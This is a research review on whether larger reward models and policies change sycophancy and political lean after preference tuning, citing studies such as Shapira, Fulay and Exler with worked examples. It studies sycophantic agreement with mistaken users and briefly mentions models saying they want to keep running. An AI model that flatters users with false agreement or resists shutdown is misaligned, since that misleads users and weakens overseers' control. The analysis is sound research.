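The reward model's size can change which answers score higher and how widely the scores are spread. A reward model that predicts preferences more confidently gives larger differences in score, so it pushes the policy harder at the same penalty, even if it ranks the answers in the same order.

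Under strong tuning, a few unusual answers can determine the direction. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially persuasive, score 3. The average agreeing answer scores only 0.3, so the reward model favors correction on average. For a policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, the exact formula gives:

| Tuning strength t | Push | Share that agree |
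|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.72 | 58% |

Light tuning makes the policy less sycophantic, but strong tuning makes it far more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which agreement rises at first and rare, highly rated corrections then reverse the rise.

If a larger reward model stopped overrating the persuasive 10% of answers, this curve would keep falling instead of dipping and then climbing. Shifting or rescaling the axes could not produce that change. So a larger reward model could remove a side effect that depends on a few answers the smaller one misjudges. But if annotators really do rate those persuasive answers highest, the larger model would still score them highly, and the curve would still climb.

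### From annotators' preferences to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues next ask when preference labels produce a positive reward gap. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the mistaken user and the other corrects them. The label tilt is the average log-odds, over all mixed pairs, that annotators choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' preferences and the reward model learns them perfectly, the reward gap equals the label tilt.

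The label tilt can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the label tilt is −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

Real reward models also make errors. Shapira and colleagues prove a lower limit on the reward gap that allows for some error:

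reward gap ≥ label tilt − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average difference between the predicted and actual preference probabilities on mixed pairs, and all of these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The theorem concerns an ideal reward model with unlimited data and capacity, which errs only because a single score per answer can't reproduce every pattern of preferences. But the proof doesn't depend on unlimited data or capacity, so the limit also holds for a reward model of any finite size. The same argument gives a matching upper limit.

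Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time in every mixed pair, so the label tilt is 0.62, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. By the formula, if a small reward model is off by 5 percentage points on average, its gap must lie between 0.06 and 1.17. If a larger one is off by 2 points, its gap must lie between 0.40 and 0.84. Greater accuracy rules out an extreme preference for agreement, but also a gap near zero. A reward model would have to be off by at least 5.6 points on average to erase the tilt.

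This argument assumes that larger reward models are more accurate on mixed pairs in particular. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally had lower error on held-out comparisons, but those comparisons covered a broad range of instructions. Prompts in which a user states a false belief may be rare in such data, so a larger model could be more accurate overall but hardly more accurate on those prompts.

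If the preference for agreement comes from the annotators, developers may have to change who does the labeling. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may choose an agreeing answer because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic policies than labels from independent annotators, but they don't test this. Users' thumbs-up clicks are labels of this kind, and OpenAI held them partly responsible for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

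### The tilt in three public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. The user suggests an answer in some prompts and challenges the model's first answer in others. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all the answers.

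On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the remaining prompts, they scored corrections higher, so tuning should make a policy less sycophantic there.

The share of prompts with a positive gap was similar for reward models of about 0.4B, 3B and 7B parameters. Shapira and colleagues conclude that choosing a larger or more sophisticated public reward model does not by itself make positive gaps less common. None of their experiments tests reward model size more directly, but this comparison is rough because the three models also differ in architecture. The share does not measure how large each gap is, so a larger reward model could have much smaller gaps on the same number of prompts.

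The instructions may also have affected the answers' style. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more confident than one written to correct them, and a reward model may score that tone higher. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain nothing to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue.

Their second experiment checked whether the gaps predict what tuning does. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a policy that had not written any of the scored answers. As n grew, that policy became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less so on prompts with a negative gap. A reward model's preference on a prompt therefore carried over from one policy's answers to another's. A public 8B Llama 3 model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic across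 all the prompts than it had been before PPO.

Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tuned the same policy against reward models of several sizes and compared how sycophantic it became. Researchers could do this by adapting the synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues. They could add a fixed bonus for agreement to the gold model's scores, use those scores to label comparisons, and train proxies of many sizes on the labels. If the tuned policies' agreement leveled off at the rate the bonus implies as the proxies grew, that would confirm that a larger reward model removes errors in learning the labels' preferences but not the bias in the labels themselves.

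### A penalty that cancels the push

Developers who can't remove a bias from the labels could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned policy while agreeing with mistaken users no more often than it did before tuning. The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer when the user is mistaken:

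λ = ln(W₁/W₀)/t, or 0 if this is negative

This is the push divided by the tuning strength, so it exactly cancels the push. Agreement returns to its rate before tuning, and no other policy that meets the condition is closer to the ordinary tuned one. Any sycophancy the policy already had remains.

The penalty λ needed to hold agreement steady depends on how strongly the developer tunes the policy. In the example with the rare persuasive answers, keeping agreement at 20% takes a λ of 0.53 at t = 1.5 and 0.86 at t = 2. If a developer set λ to 0.53 and then tuned to t = 2, agreement would rise to 33%. W₁ and W₀ depend on the policy's answers and the reward model's scores, so a developer who enlarged either model would also have to reset the penalty.

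Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version that applies one penalty to all prompts in which the user is mistaken. They did not test either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-n answers less sycophantic.

The method depends on detecting agreement reliably, which can be hard when a policy endorses a claim only through tone or selective emphasis. A policy tuned against a flawed detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know when the user is wrong, because penalizing agreement with users who are right would make the policy less accurate.

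### A lean that the labels did not mention

Some biases seem to arise without misread labels or biased annotators. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. Most of these models also scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones.

"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" trained reward models based on Pythia models of 160M, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on four sets of facts: scientific questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit false answers, and simple facts generated by language models. Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair as a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length.

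In 11 of the 12 combinations of reward model size and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher on average than right-leaning ones. The gap usually grew with reward model size. Larger models may also spread their scores more widely, which would enlarge the gap without making the lean more consistent.

Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one labeled dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style, such as using fewer negations. A simple model that saw only sequences of three words reproduced the left lean for the generated facts, but showed no clear relationship to it on the other three datasets.

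The results by topic don't support accuracy as the main explanation for the left lean of these reward models. Left-leaning statements about climate change are often closer to the scientific consensus, but the lean on that topic was about average. The lean was strongest on labor unions, and the reward models favored the right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues suspect the reward models may draw on associations learned in pretraining. If so, a larger model could show a stronger political lean because it has learned more about which claims and opinions tend to appear together. The training labels don't cover political opinions, so fitting them more accurately would not correct the lean.

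Fulay and colleagues found a similar pattern in three public reward models trained on human preferences. All three favored left-leaning statements, and the larger models favored them more, but the models also differed in training data and methods. The researchers tuned no policies, so their results don't show how much of the lean a policy would pick up.

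## Do larger policies shift further in the views they state?

Several studies find that larger chat models give more left-leaning answers to political questions than smaller ones. It is much less clear whether preference tuning shifts a larger policy further. Most of these studies test only finished models, so the difference between sizes could already exist after pretraining. Small models also answer political questions inconsistently, and a model can look neutral because its left- and right-leaning answers cancel out.

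### How researchers score a stated view

Most researchers give the model a questionnaire with fixed answer choices. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Voting-advice tools instead use statements about current policy and compare the user's answers with those of political parties.

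*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool with a new edition before every major election. Each model had to answer yes, neutral or no to the 38 statements in one edition, such as "A general speed limit should apply on all highways." A model that answers yes to the speed limit gets 1 point of agreement with a party that also says yes, half a point with a neutral party and none with a party that says no. The model's alignment with a party is its average score over all 38 statements.

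The researchers then combined the alignments into one left–right score. They imagined a parliament in which five German parties hold seats according to how well each matches the model. Each party has a position between −1 and 1, based on where it sits in the real chamber, and the score is the average position of all the seats. These are the alignments of two Llama 3 models that answered in English:

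| Party | Position | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | −1 | 63.2% | 79.0% |
| SPD | −0.5 | 61.8% | 69.7% |
| Greens | 0 | 61.8% | 69.7% |
| CDU/CSU | 0.5 | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| AfD | 1 | 38.2% | 25.0% |

If the parties hold seats in proportion to these percentages, the 8B model is about 13% left of center and the 70B model about 25%. A model would score 100% only if Die Linke held every seat. The Greens count as the exact center because of where they sit, so agreeing with them pulls a model's score toward zero, even though Exler and colleagues describe them as center-left.

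Voting-advice tools cover only the statements their editors chose. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) therefore compared models with real votes in parliament, which cover many more issues. It also found that models lean left, matching the votes of left and center-left parties more closely than those of right-wing parties.

### Larger models lean further left

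Exler and colleagues tested seven open models, and all of them leaned left. The average lean was 9% for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for the two with 32 billion and 22% for the two with 70 billion. On the same scale, the German parliament was 37% to the right.

The fairest comparison is between models from the same developer and generation. The published alignments imply that the score rose from about 11% to 19% between the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and from about 13% to 24% between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. The 32B models came from other developers, who trained them to reason at length before answering, so their rank may not be due to size.

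Mistral 7B also lowers the average for the smallest group. It answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements and scored about 4% over both languages. Without it, the small models would average about 12%, close to the 14% of the 32B models. The gap between the small models and the 70B models would remain.

Neutral answers automatically lower the score. A model that always answers "neutral" gets half a point of agreement with every party that takes a side, so those parties all receive the same number of seats and the score is zero. Exler and colleagues argue that neutral answers are not simply centrist, because parties sometimes choose neutral too.

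The language of the statements mattered less than model size. The average score was 13.5% for the German originals and 15.0% for the English translations, but individual models' scores changed by 3.5 percentage points on average, some in the opposite direction. Llama 2 7B was 6.8 points further left in English, while DeepSeek R1 and Mistral were further left in German. Both Llama 3 models gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English. Release date had about as much effect as language, with the Llama 3 models scoring about 3 points higher than Llama 2 models of comparable size. Both effects are about a quarter of the 13-point gap between the smallest and largest groups.

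A model can also show a political leaning without being asked for its opinion. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, had seven models judge whether sentences were positive, neutral or negative about a politician. They put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences, in six languages. The name should not affect the answer for a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", so a model that calls it positive for one politician and neutral for another must be reacting to the name.

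The models rated a sentence more positively when it named a left, center-left or centrist politician, and more negatively when it named one on the right or far right. These differences were larger in Qwen-72B and Llama-3-70B than in the 7B and 8B versions. For example, Llama-3-8B showed no significant bias against far-right politicians in Arabic, but Llama-3-70B did. Qwen-72B's judgments were also more similar across languages than Qwen-7B's.

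Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text. Part of the effect could come from larger models knowing more politicians' parties, since a model that doesn't know a politician's party can't treat the politician differently because of it. The test therefore shows that political associations affect larger models more, but not that those models would state stronger opinions.

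*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to seven tuned models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each proposition. As model size increased, the answers moved toward the libertarian left.

### Inconsistent answers can look neutral

Suppose a small model and a large model both take the left-wing side on 70% of questions when they answer by content. The small model answers by content on only 25% of questions and picks at random on the rest, while the large one answers by content on 95%. The small model then gives left-wing answers 55% of the time and the large one 69%. Subtracting the share of right-wing answers gives a lean of 10 points for the small model and 38 for the large one, so the large model looks almost four times as partisan even though their views are the same.

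In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) designed a version of the Political Compass Test that can detect this. They tested tuned Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B and tuned Qwen 3 models from 4B to 32B. Each model answered under 300 sampled combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order, and at three levels of numerical precision.

They balanced the order and labels of the options so that a model answering at random, or always picking the same position, would score exactly at the center. Without this balancing, a model that always chose the first option would score 4.4 points toward the authoritarian end of an axis from −10 to 10.

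Debevc and colleagues also looked beneath the averages. For each proposition, they took the model's most likely answer and recorded whether it pointed toward the libertarian left, and whether it was one of the two "strongly" options. Random answers would score 50% on both measures. These are the Gemma 3 results without any political instructions in the prompt:

| Model | Economic answers that lean left | Social answers that lean libertarian | Economic answers that are "strongly" agree or disagree |
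|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| 4B | 56% | 57% | 61% |
| 12B | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| 27B | 71% | 70% | 61% |

The 1B model gave strong answers more often than any larger model, but these split evenly between left and right, so its average position was near the center even though few of its answers were moderate. In the Qwen family, the share of left-leaning economic answers rose from 55% at 4B to 67% at 32B, and the libertarian share of social answers rose from 55% to 69%.

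The Gemma results are close to those of the invented models, whose left-wing shares were 55% and 69%. The whole trend could therefore come from larger models expressing the same lean more consistently, though a lean that gets stronger with size could also produce it. Debevc and colleagues cautiously interpret their results as a left-libertarian tendency among models capable enough to respond to the propositions reliably, and they note that four sizes per family show only a descriptive pattern.

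Larger models were also easier to push toward a political position. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis without instructions, +6.94 when told to adopt a free-market persona and −7.42 when told to adopt a Marxist one. The scores of smaller models changed much less, which also suggests that they respond weakly to the content of a question.

One way to reduce the problem is to count only the questions that a model answers reliably. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries, translated into English where necessary. It sampled 30 answers to each prompt and checked whether the model's position stayed the same when the statement was paraphrased or the order of the options was swapped. It also checked whether the position reversed when the statement was negated or replaced with its opposite.

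The table shows the results for the chat versions of Llama 2. The two agreement columns use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A model that understood every negation would score close to −1 in the third column.

| Respondent | Agreement after paraphrasing | Agreement after negation | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | 36% |
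| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | 75% |
| Humans | 0.90 | −0.69 | not tested |

The 70B model handled paraphrases as well as people did but was much worse at negation. The 7B model often agreed with both a statement and its negation. Someone who tested only the original statements would have mistaken some of this for political opinion.

After Ceron and colleagues removed the unreliable answers, the models still matched left-leaning parties best. The lean was strongest in the 70B model and weakest in Llama 2 7B. This suggests that inconsistency doesn't explain the whole effect of size, but the evidence is weak because few of the small models' answers remained. Ceron and colleagues conclude that researchers can reliably claim a left lean only for models with at least 20 billion parameters.

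The left lean wasn't uniform across issues. The medium and large models favored a larger welfare state and a liberal society, but Llama 2 13B and the largest models also favored law-and-order policies usually associated with the right. The models generally took no clear side on migration. A single left–right score combines these positions, so it can move left with model size even if some stated views don't.

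### Consistency does not always rise with size

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, found a much less regular pattern with real political posts. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models to choose between support, oppose, neutral and not sure. Five versions of the question asked about agreement, support, favorability, alignment and compatibility. This table shows how consistent the tuned models were across the five versions:

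| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.4% (1B) | 36.9% (3B) | 62.0% (8B) |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled models | 22.6% (1.5B) | 40.5% (7B) | 46.5% (14B) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1B) | 64.2% (4B) | 49.9% (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 54.8% (3B) | 70.8% (7B) | 54.5% (14B) |

Consistency rose steadily with model size only in the DeepSeek family. In Gemma and Qwen, the middle model was the most consistent. Consistency did not generally improve with size, even without the neutral and "not sure" answers.

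These results don't directly contradict Ceron and colleagues, because the tests measure different things. All five questions ask about the same post, so a model that supports every post would score as perfectly consistent. Negating the statements, as Ceron and colleagues did, would expose a model that supports everything. Osman and colleagues found that one model, DictaLM, never opposed any political group, which they see as a possible sign of sycophancy. The posts are also harder to interpret than questionnaire items, because they often depend on missing context. Osman and colleagues add that the models they could run may have been too small to hold consistent positions.

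The irregular pattern makes it harder to correct for inconsistency. If inconsistency always fell with model size, a researcher could use a model's size to estimate how much inconsistency flattened its score. Because it doesn't, each model needs its own test.

### Did tuning cause the trend?

As with sycophancy, a trend among finished models can't show whether tuning did more to the larger ones. Exler and colleagues did not compare base and tuned versions, and three invented sets of base-model scores would all fit their averages of 9% and 22%:

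| Where the effect of size arises | Small base model | Change from tuning | 70B base model | Change from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0% | +9 points | 13% | +9 points |
| Tuning | 0% | +9 points | 0% | +22 points |
| Both | 0% | +9 points | 6% | +16 points |

Only the second and third rows show a larger side effect of tuning in the larger model. Exler and colleagues suspect that the lean comes from the training data, which would fit the first row, but they did not test this.

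*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gave an early reason to suspect that tuning shifts the views models state. It compared models' answers with public opinion surveys and found that training on human feedback seemed to widen the gap between the two. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. But a result from one model at one size can't show how the effect depends on size.

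*Only a Little to the Left*, by Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), compared base and tuned models directly. They used the Political Compass Test and political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey which they consider more scientifically sound than the Compass. Eleven models answered 89 statements, each in 30 versions, mostly in free text. A separate classifier labeled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

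Faulborn and colleagues scored each model by taking its rate of agreement with right-wing statements minus its rate of disagreement with them. They then subtracted the same figure for left-wing statements and halved the result. A negative score means a left lean. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a habit of agreeing isn't mistaken for a political opinion.

The base models scored around zero, while their tuned versions leaned left in all three open model families. Size made little difference among the tuned models. The 13B Llama model scored close to the 7B Llama model, and the 40B Falcon model scored close to the 7B Falcon model. GPT-4 was near the center while the older GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, so a newer and more capable model doesn't necessarily lean further.

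Of these families, only Llama had both a base and a tuned model at two sizes, 7B and 13B. Both base models were near zero and both tuned models leaned left by similar amounts, so tuning shifted them about equally. Comparing 7B with 13B would miss an effect that appears only at 70B, where Exler and colleagues saw the largest gap.

The base models' zero scores have the same problem as the small models' zeros. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt said "Please respond to the provided statement." An average of zero over such answers doesn't mean the base model is neutral. If tuning mainly taught the model to answer questions coherently, tuning could reveal a lean learned in pretraining as well as add a new one. Ceron and colleagues could not test this because their base models gave no reliable answers.

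*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that the Llama and OLMo base models didn't answer yes or no when given only a question, so their bias couldn't be calculated. Adding examples to the prompt made it possible to compare base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo on seven questions.

Tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the lean on several. It reversed the lean on stay-at-home parenting in both the 8B and 70B Llama models, and on digitalization in the 70B model. These results don't show a steady leftward shift that grows with model size, though seven questions and two Llama sizes are too few to rule one out.

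Tuning can also make a model less willing to state a view. Osman and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of three models and found that the tuned versions gave neutral answers much more often:

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have encouraged political neutrality. If developers do this more for their larger models, those models could score closer to the center even if they had learned stronger associations in pretraining. An average near zero can therefore come from balanced opinions, random answers or training to stay neutral, and telling these apart requires the answers to individual questions.

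A model's answers to direct questions may also differ from its behavior elsewhere. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarizes research in which tuned models showed less explicit social bias than base models, but implicit biases persisted. A questionnaire could miss a political lean that appears when the same model judges sentences about politicians, so the two methods might show different effects of policy size.

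As in the sycophancy studies, supervised fine-tuning may account for some of the difference between base and tuned models. Preference tuning could itself move a policy's views through the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models. Testing whether it does would require asking policies of several sizes the same questions before and after preference tuning, with the same reward model throughout.

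### What models say about themselves

The political studies don't cover self-descriptions, such as a stated wish to keep running, and a trend in answers about taxes or speed limits doesn't show how answers about being shut down would change. The same measurement problems would apply to self-descriptions. For example, a small model might say that it wants to keep running, then say that it doesn't when the question is slightly reworded.

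The closest evidence in these studies comes from Debevc and colleagues, who told models to answer as centrists and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers. In Gemma 3 27B, the share of "strongly" answers on economic questions fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. With the same instruction, 53% of Gemma 3 4B's economic answers leaned left, barely above chance. The larger model's centrist answers therefore leaned more clearly left by this test's definition, although a questionnaire's center need not match the center of public opinion in any country.
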